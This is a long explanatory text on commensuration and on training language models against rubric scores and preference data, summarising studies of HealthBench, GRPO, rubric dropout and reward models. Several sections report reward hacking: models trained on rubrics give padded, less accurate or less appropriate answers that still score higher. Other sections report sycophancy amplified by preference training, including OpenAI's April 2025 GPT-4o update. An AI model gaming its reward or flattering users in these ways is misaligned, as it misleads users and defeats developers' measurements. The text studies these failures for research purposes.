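Sociologists use the term "commensuration" for comparing different things by a common metric. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it in *U.S. News & World Report*'s rankings of American law schools, and they discuss the results in an interview, *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021). The magazine used one formula for every school. The formula gave no credit for training lawyers for public service or admitting people whom the profession had long excluded, so schools with these aims could lose rank by achieving them. Deans knew that the rankings missed much of what was good about their schools, but they had to rely on them because applicants did.

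Numbers are useful to people who are too far from the work to judge it. Sauder sat on a university committee that assessed researchers from many fields, and could judge a mathematician's work only from the department chair's descriptions. Similarly, an executive choosing between two chatbots won't read 10,000 comments, but can easily understand that one chatbot won 54% of its comparisons. A single number also shortens arguments. Sauder felt pressure on such committees not to raise every problem with a measure, because then "nothing would get done".

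The convenience hides uncertainty as well as detail. Espeland points out that judgements look more certain the further they get from the people who made them. The annotators may have found many of the choices close or confusing, but the executive sees only the 54%. The executive also doesn't see the work behind the figure, including meetings like those in Sofia where a manager tried to standardise everyone's understanding. Espeland and Stevens (2008), in *A Sociology of Quantification*, include this work among five aspects of quantification that they think deserve study. Miceli and colleagues want datasets to come with a record of who chose the categories and who settled disagreements.

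Organisations don't reduce every decision to numbers, even when they could. Before an American university gives a professor tenure, colleagues read and discuss the candidate's work and ask outside experts for letters. Espeland thinks they do this because the decision matters so much to the candidate's career. A developer could similarly use win rates for routine comparisons but have people read the annotators' comments before it offers a chatbot for medical advice.

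## What happens when a model is trained on rubric scores?

A flawed rubric does limited harm when someone uses it only to compare finished answers. But when a developer trains a model on the scores, the model changes in whatever ways raise them, including ways the rubric's author didn't foresee. Researchers have reported large gains from this kind of training, but they have also found models that score higher while giving worse answers.

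### One round of training

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model in training writes a group of answers, often 16. A judge model scores each answer against the rubric, and that score is the answer's reward. To calculate an answer's "advantage", GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The process repeats with new prompts, often for hundreds of steps.

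Suppose a model writes four answers to the chest-pain question, and all four say to call an ambulance and cover aspirin. With the rubric from the earlier example, they score as follows:

| Answer | What else it contains | Rubric score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0.58 | −0.86 |
| 2 | Nothing | 0.58 | −0.86 |
| 3 | Warning symptoms | 0.75 | +0.12 |
| 4 | Warning symptoms, questions about history, a disclaimer | 1.00 | +1.59 |

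Mentioning an ambulance has the highest weight in the rubric, but it has no effect on this update because every answer does it. The model learns only from score differences within the group, and here those all come from minor criteria. Once a model reliably meets the essential criteria, the minor ones determine what it learns next.

### The gains that made rubric training popular

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Other language models wrote a rubric for each question, using a reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric gives 5 points for the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), and fewer for details such as showing the calculation.

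The best version of this training raised scores on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, by up to 31% compared with training on a judge model's plain 1-to-10 ratings. It raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7%. This was the version in which the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so the 31% isn't evidence for the weighted sum. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench, shows where the improvement came from:

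| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain ratings | 23.9% |
| Ratings by a judge that saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by a model did about as well as human-written ones if the model had seen a good answer. But showing the judge that answer without a rubric produced about two-thirds of the rubrics' improvement over plain ratings.

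HealthBench is also a favourable test for this method because it too scores answers with rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, for training and testing. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, since a model gets no credit on a multiple-choice test for mentioning relevant points.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) built checklists from users' instructions. Small models wrote answers of varying quality, and a larger model listed the ways those answers could fail. A judge model then scored pairs of answers on each item, with help from a small program for items that code could check exactly, such as the number of commas. The higher-scoring answer in each pair became the preferred one for direct preference optimization, so the judge didn't repeatedly score the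 model's new answers during training, as it would under GRPO.

Training on checklist scores was the only method tested that improved the model on all five tests. On FollowBench, it raised the share of answers that met every one of a user's constraints from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with either of two reward models trained on preferences lowered that share. However, one of those reward models did better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, with a win rate of 44.8% against 36.2%. Checklists therefore seem most useful when users state explicit requirements.

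A checklist can help a judge tell a good answer from a bad one. In one example, two models were asked to translate a greeting into Spanish. One wrote a correct sentence, and the other produced a jumble of several languages. A judge without a checklist gave both 100 out of 100. With a checklist that included accuracy, the same judge gave the correct sentence 95 and the jumble 0.

Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. Chen and colleagues describe work in which training on a mixture of checkable problems and open-ended questions scored by rubric produced a better model than training on either alone. In mathematics, rubrics can penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

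In their first experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer it was supposed to give, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

### How HealthBench works

HealthBench is the main test in this debate, and some researchers also train on its rubrics. Its criteria add points for good features and subtract points for faults. A judge model assigns the points, and an answer's score is their total divided by the positive points available. HealthBench also has 34 "consensus" criteria, which physicians wrote to apply across many conversations. One theme they cover is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

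HealthBench's makers checked the judging against 60,896 verdicts from physicians. They used a balanced F1 score, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies passes and failures. A perfect match scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that the average physician scored 0.65 against other physicians' verdicts, while GPT-4.1, the original judge, scored 0.71. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the study's main judge, scored 0.62.

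GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians at least as often as they agreed with one another, but physicians often disagreed even about single yes-or-no criteria. These figures also come from judging existing answers, so they don't show how a judge performs once a model has been trained to score highly with it.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric score can rise without the answers improving. The judge may credit answers for criteria they don't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the answers get worse in a way that no criterion covers.

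To study judging errors, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They also set up a panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training. Every 25 steps, they calculated how much of the credit the training judge had just started giving was rejected by all three panel models.

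| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The weak judge had seemed fairly accurate before training, agreeing with the panel on 83% of criteria for the model's medical answers, compared with 92% for the stronger judge. But training favours answers that benefit from a judge's mistakes. Across the four runs, the weak judge gave about seven times as much false credit as the stronger one.

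Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the better judge made fewer. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge read something into the answer that it never stated. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how much of an answer a judge requires before giving credit. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the chatbot to ask where the patient lives. The chatbot says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

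Fan and Yoon then took 1,000 answers that had received credit and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The required content therefore had some effect on the judges, but most of the credit didn't depend on it.

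### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric by having the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained by the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

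| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics rewarded answers far more for including things than for avoiding them. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one measured. About 90% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, and 8.6% went to being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6%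 to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Even a criterion meant to catch a fault can reward an answer for including something. For example, the bicarbonate rubric's only "pitfall" deducts a point if the answer doesn't mention the risk of correcting the patient's blood too quickly.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from RubricHub, the machine-written collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used. The question is at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and the answer is mostly between 1 and 4. The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and a third requires two names for the condition to appear at least twice each.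 Two criteria call for a short, focused answer, but a long answer could fail both and still meet most of the other 14.

### How strong is the evidence for harm?

The link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance of criteria to see whether the problem went away. In their analysis of individual prompts, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false didn't rise. The correctness scale ran from 7 for no errors to 1 for five or more, so a longer answer could score lower even if each sentence was as reliable as before. More errors are still bad for a patient, but the fall in factual correctness ratings doesn't show that the model had become worse at medicine.

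The judges also followed a template when they worked without the rubric. Their instructions named the five qualities in the table, explained how to rate each one, and said that an answer with many items and several errors should score lower than a shorter, accurate one. This standard is reasonable, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. The experiment therefore shows that two templates can lead to opposite verdicts, but not which verdict people would share, because no person compared the answers.

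The main model was small, with 7 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only with the weak judge, and false credit grew in the same way. They ran each configuration once. When they repeated the comparison on HealthBench, whose physicians gave 76% of the weight to presence criteria, the conflict was milder. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts when it used the rubric and the original on 57% when it did not.

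### Better coverage, less appropriate advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on a judge's overall impression. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on weighted sums of medical criteria and then gave it two scores. "Coverage" is the usual HealthBench score, based on the criteria for each conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which weren't used in training.

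Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers trained the model again and tracked its progress, more than half of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in the text.

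In a comparison across four fields, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

They also had two judge models compare medical answers without a rubric. Where there was a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94% of the time. On science answers, the figures were 1% and 90%, so a researcher who used only one judge could have concluded that either model was better, depending on the judge.

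### Is adding up the points to blame?

The clinical researchers blame the weighted sum, because a model can make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. To test this, they kept the criteria the same and changed how they converted the verdicts into a reward. They also tried their own method, ProRubric, which rewrites the criteria as two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every requirement in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

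| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

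Shorter answers and heavier weights made almost no difference. Every change to how the verdicts were combined helped, so the weighted sum is part of the problem. Even the best of these changes recovered only about two-fifths of the lost appropriateness.

The researchers attribute the remaining loss to points that still add up across groups. This is probably not the full explanation, because appropriateness was no higher in the last row of the table, where everything is in one group and a model can't make up points in another. Some of the rest probably comes from what the criteria ask for, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest. An answer has to be long to satisfy a long list of criteria, however the points are combined.

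The highest appropriateness score, 66.3, came from a method without reinforcement learning, in which the model imitated ready-made answers, each the best of six by rubric score. This model also scored slightly higher than ProRubric on HealthBench overall. This suggests that using a rubric once, to choose good answers, is safer than training against it for hundreds of steps. This approach depends on having good answers to imitate, though, and copying expert answers gave Gunjal and colleagues their lowest score. The imitating model also lost 5.7 points on a multiple-choice medical exam, while ProRubric lost almost nothing.

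### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A model might learn to open every answer with bullet points because this satisfies "well-organized". If that criterion counts only some of the time, the habit raises the score less reliably. The same remaining criteria apply to every answer to a prompt, so comparisons among them are still fair.

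They scored their models every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one that cost about 20 times as much. The training judge's scores kept rising. The stronger judge's scores rose, peaked and then fell, even with dropout. These are its scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
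| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half dropped at random | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline, most clearly in science. The medical results are less certain. The largest medical gain came from a 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 26.2 late in training with dropout and 23.2 without it. But a second run of the same model with dropout averaged 23.1. Most other settings had only one run, so chance may have affected those results too.

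RubricHub's repetitive criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a unit. This added 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparisons, but the largest gain again came from the setting where repeated runs differed by about three points.

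### Stopping training in time

Stopping training at the peak may be a simpler remedy. In the table, an ordinary run stopped there would have beaten the late average with dropout in both fields. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score doesn't show when the peak has passed, and frequent checks by a stronger judge are expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need another judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the model has absorbed the rubrics' criteria. In all four runs, this measure and the panel's rubric score peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the measure can detect only a failure to satisfy the rubric. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, it kept improving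 until the end, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

### Revising rubrics during training

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes both the judging and the rubric. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the types of criteria that the model often fails. A language model can also propose clearer wording, such as "asks for the patient's location" in place of "considers the patient's location". The method accepts the new wording only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel and keeps the original meaning.

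Training Qwen3-4B with MetaRubric instead of ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy on PubMedQA, a test about medical research, from 72.4% to 78.4%, and its score on the accuracy criteria in HealthBench's hardest conversations from 10.56 to 13.02. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes the training algorithm but not the rubric, reached 76.6% and 13.28. MetaRubric outperformed Dr. GRPO in most other comparisons, but usually by a small margin, and Fan and Yoon trained each model only once.

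The revised rubric was of little use by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained a new model on its final version, the HealthBench score was 9.04, lower than with ordinary training on the original rubric. Part of the benefit of revision may come from correcting a model's mistakes while it is still making them. A developer therefore can't count on revising a rubric with one model and reusing it for the next.

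In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria to the rubric while the model is learning. A language model compares pairs of answers and writes new criteria based on the differences it finds. These criteria can cover faults that nobody expected, such as giving an overview instead of an answer. Models trained this way scored higher than models trained on fixed human-written rubrics or on a judge's ratings. The test rubrics didn't include any of the new criteria, so the models weren't simply earning points for meeting them. But the tests still scored answers by rubric, so they don't show whether people would have preferred the answers.

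## What does a model learn from comparisons without reasons?

Unlike a rubric, which lists the qualities to be rewarded, a comparison usually comes without a reason. A reward model trained on comparisons gives higher scores to answers with whatever features predict winning, even if nobody chose an answer because of those features.

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers to medical questions and always choose the correct one. If the correct answer is also the longer one in 90 pairs, a reward model that only measured length would predict 90 of the 100 choices. To get the other ten right, it would have to tell good medical advice from bad, which is much harder. The reward model could therefore learn a bias towards long answers that the annotators didn't have. Annotators who simply liked long answers would have made most of the same choices. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point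 out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, however many a developer collects.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. Three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalise that emphasis even when a user asks about sustainability.

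### Confident answers hide their errors

Annotators can also be misled themselves. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models answer requests under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a smaller sample carefully themselves. These are the shares of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

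| Tone | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. Cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

Other crowdworkers rated the answers' quality and assertiveness from 1 to 5, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that a confident tone raised the quality ratings, because good answers may sound more assured. The study used ratings rather than pairwise choices, but a reward model trained on either could learn to score confident-sounding answers higher.

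### Do annotators prefer flattery?

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or please them when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected which answer was chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of being chosen. But being truthful also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

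Researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, though for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. Part of the 95% may therefore be due to the model scoring fuller answers higher. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

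Agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the one it beat:

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) |
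|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The more agreeable answer had a modest advantage, often largest where agreement was appropriate, but the exceptions varied by dataset. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the advantage was 23.4 points in Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer did slightly better. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which may make them more likely to prefer supportive answers, but the difference could also arise because the datasets contain different claims and answers.

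These results are evidence against the idea that annotators generally like flattery, but a reward model could still learn to reward it. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, annotators have good reason to prefer responses that agree with the user, and the reward model may then reward agreement with false claims too.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes such a bias worse. In a simplified version of their model, a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores d points higher than every correction. After ideal training, the share becomes

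new share = p × e^(βd) / (p × e^(βd) + 1 − p)

where β is how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original chatbot.

Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which gives a Bradley-Terry gap d of 0.20. If the chatbot originally agrees half the time, after training it agrees 55% of the time when β is 1, 73% when β is 5 and 88% when β is 10. A slight preference among annotators can therefore become the chatbot's usual behaviour. If the chatbot originally agrees only 1% of the time, it agrees just 7% of the time after training even when β is 10, so a chatbot that already resists false beliefs is much less likely to end up agreeing with them.

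Real scores vary within each group, so the effect of optimizing for them depends on whether agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. This may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes during reinforcement learning, but repeated mistakes became less common when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from another chatbot.

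### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

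The usual measures didn't reveal the problem. Scores on OpenAI's test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had only this unease as a reason to hold back the update. It went ahead, and later called that "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking releases on the basis of such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

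Like a comparison without reasons, a thumbs-up doesn't explain the user's preference. OpenAI's account, which it called an early assessment, doesn't establish how much the clicks contributed to the sycophancy. It reported no experiment that removed the clicks and kept the other changes. It is clearer that the testers noticed something that didn't show up in the measures, though they hadn't identified it as sycophancy.

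### Pooling choices made for different reasons

A dataset can also combine choices made for opposite reasons, and developers often mix datasets with conflicting preferences. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes help an answer win on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. In Arena, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often when the other answer is harmful, while HH-RLHF's annotators prefer chatbots to refuse violent or illegal requests.

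Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they had. They prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by their average win rate, which is equivalent to ranking them by Borda count. The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

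Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

A wins both of its comparisons, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers B to C. Xing's example had the same pattern because annotators missed some faults, but here it occurs without anyone making a mistake.

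B is arguably a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45% rank A last. But if the developer had left out C, A would have come first with 55%. This scoring method also gives annotators a reason to misreport their views. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.45 and C's would rise to 0.50, so A would win. They would have to guess how others will vote, and the proof doesn't show that annotators actually misreport their views this way.

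Pooling people's choices can also hurt a minority with more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which benefits most users a little but means the students who need the money may never hear of it.

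### Correcting for known biases

One response is to measure a feature such as length and remove its influence on the score. This requires a list of features that shouldn't count, which a bare choice doesn't provide. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models for biases related to length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Someone also has to decide when a feature is irrelevant, since a longer answer may be better because it says more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) avoids this problem by using school maths problems, where an answer can be short or long and still be correct.

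Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in runs without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. The reward model still gave higher scores to other features that go along with quality, and the chatbot learned to exploit those instead. Tests on existing answers miss this problem because it appears only in the answers the chatbot writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none provided the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed without another taking its place.

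A developer can also constrain a reward model so that a known fault never raises an answer's score. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers using Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers then fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights. This works only if the reward model scores named behaviours separately.

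A reward model trained on Arena's data picked the right answer 8.9% of the time on a safety test, where guessing would get 25%. Movva and colleagues found comparisons in which voters had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal, and reversed up to 1,000 of them. Accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no loss in overall performance. This correction depends on a developer's decision that the voters were wrong, which no one could determine from the votes alone.

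### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. In the example, answer A would ideally get a wider distribution than B, because people either love A or rank it last.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model could often tell from the prompt which instruction applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs under the opposite instruction. They then tried the reward models on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

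| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, judged by its average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, judged by its low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten possible scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers also chose to be cautious and judge each answer by the low end of its range. That suits jailbreaks, where the helpful answer is often the dangerous one. Under the same rule, a good answer on a contested subject could score low merely because people disagree about it. The benefit may also be smaller on other data, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the conflict in theirs.

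The reward model has to estimate the range of scores from conflicting choices about similar answers, because a single choice doesn't show how much scores vary. The estimate also depends on an assumed shape for the distribution. Like a split vote, a wide range doesn't show why annotators disagreed.

### Separate models for different groups

If the developer knew who had made each choice in the Borda example, one reward model could favour A for the 55% and another could favour B for the 45%. This requires a record of each annotator's identity or group, and some way to tell which group a new user belongs to. Choices can also be grouped by the instructions annotators followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model only on choices about harm. It preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of jailbreaks, but matched annotators' choices about helpfulness 49.5% of the time, no better than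 guessing. A second model, trained only on choices about helpfulness, matched those choices 72.6% of the time but preferred the harmful answer for 52.4% of jailbreaks. A developer with both models still has to decide how to combine them.

Community Alignment records who made each choice. Movva and colleagues used this to estimate that 18% of its annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, although annotators overall prefer lists. They let the weight on this feature vary from person to person. With up to 16 conversations from each annotator, this raised a standard measure of how well the model predicted that person's other choices by about 1.1 percentage points. The gain is small, but they chose formatting partly because personalizing it is low-risk. Adapting to each person's politics might predict more choices but tell people only what they already believe.

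Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some reason for this caution. When they placed a description of the user directly before the user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. They provided this information as text and didn't train separate reward models, so the two methods may not carry the same risk.

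## Can written reasons restore what the template dropped?

The simplest way to find out why an annotator preferred an answer is to ask. One annotator in the chest-pain example said that answer B had everything, "but I had to hunt for the ambulance bit". Neither the votes nor the rubric recorded this. Developers can collect such remarks and train on them in several ways, but nearly all of these shorten the remarks before a model learns from them.

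### Five ways to add language

| What the annotator supplies | How developers train on it | What goes missing again |
|---|---|---|
| A justification beside a choice | A judge model learns to write a similar explanation before it picks a winner | Anything that doesn't affect the pick, if only the pick is graded |
| A free critique of one answer | A model learns to write critiques, or software turns them into scores or yes-or-no criteria | Remarks that fit no criterion |
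| An edited answer | A model learns to imitate the edit or to prefer it to the original | The reason for each change |
| Comments on marked passages | A reward model learns to score each passage | The wording, if each comment becomes a type of error |
| An interview about preferences | A model reads the transcript and predicts the person's choices | Whatever the interviewer didn't ask about |

In an early attempt in 2022, Scheurer and colleagues had a person comment on a summary and a language model write several revisions, then trained the model on the revision that followed the comment best. In 2023, Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark faulty passages and label the type of fault, then trained a separate reward model for each type. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, also from 2023, tested interviews in which a language model asked people open-ended questions, then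 used the answers to predict their decisions about new cases.

### Ratings, choices and reasons for the same answers

The most direct test of justifications comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. For Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators rated two answers to the same prompt from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice in about 100 words. The researchers kept 7,118 pairs with a clear winner. They could therefore train reward models on different records of the same answers and test them on RewardBench, which checks how often a reward model favours the better of two answers:

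| What the model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices with strengths | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices with strengths | 93.7 |
| Choices, with a judge model that names the winner | 90.0 |
| Choices and justifications, with a judge model that explains first | 88.1 |

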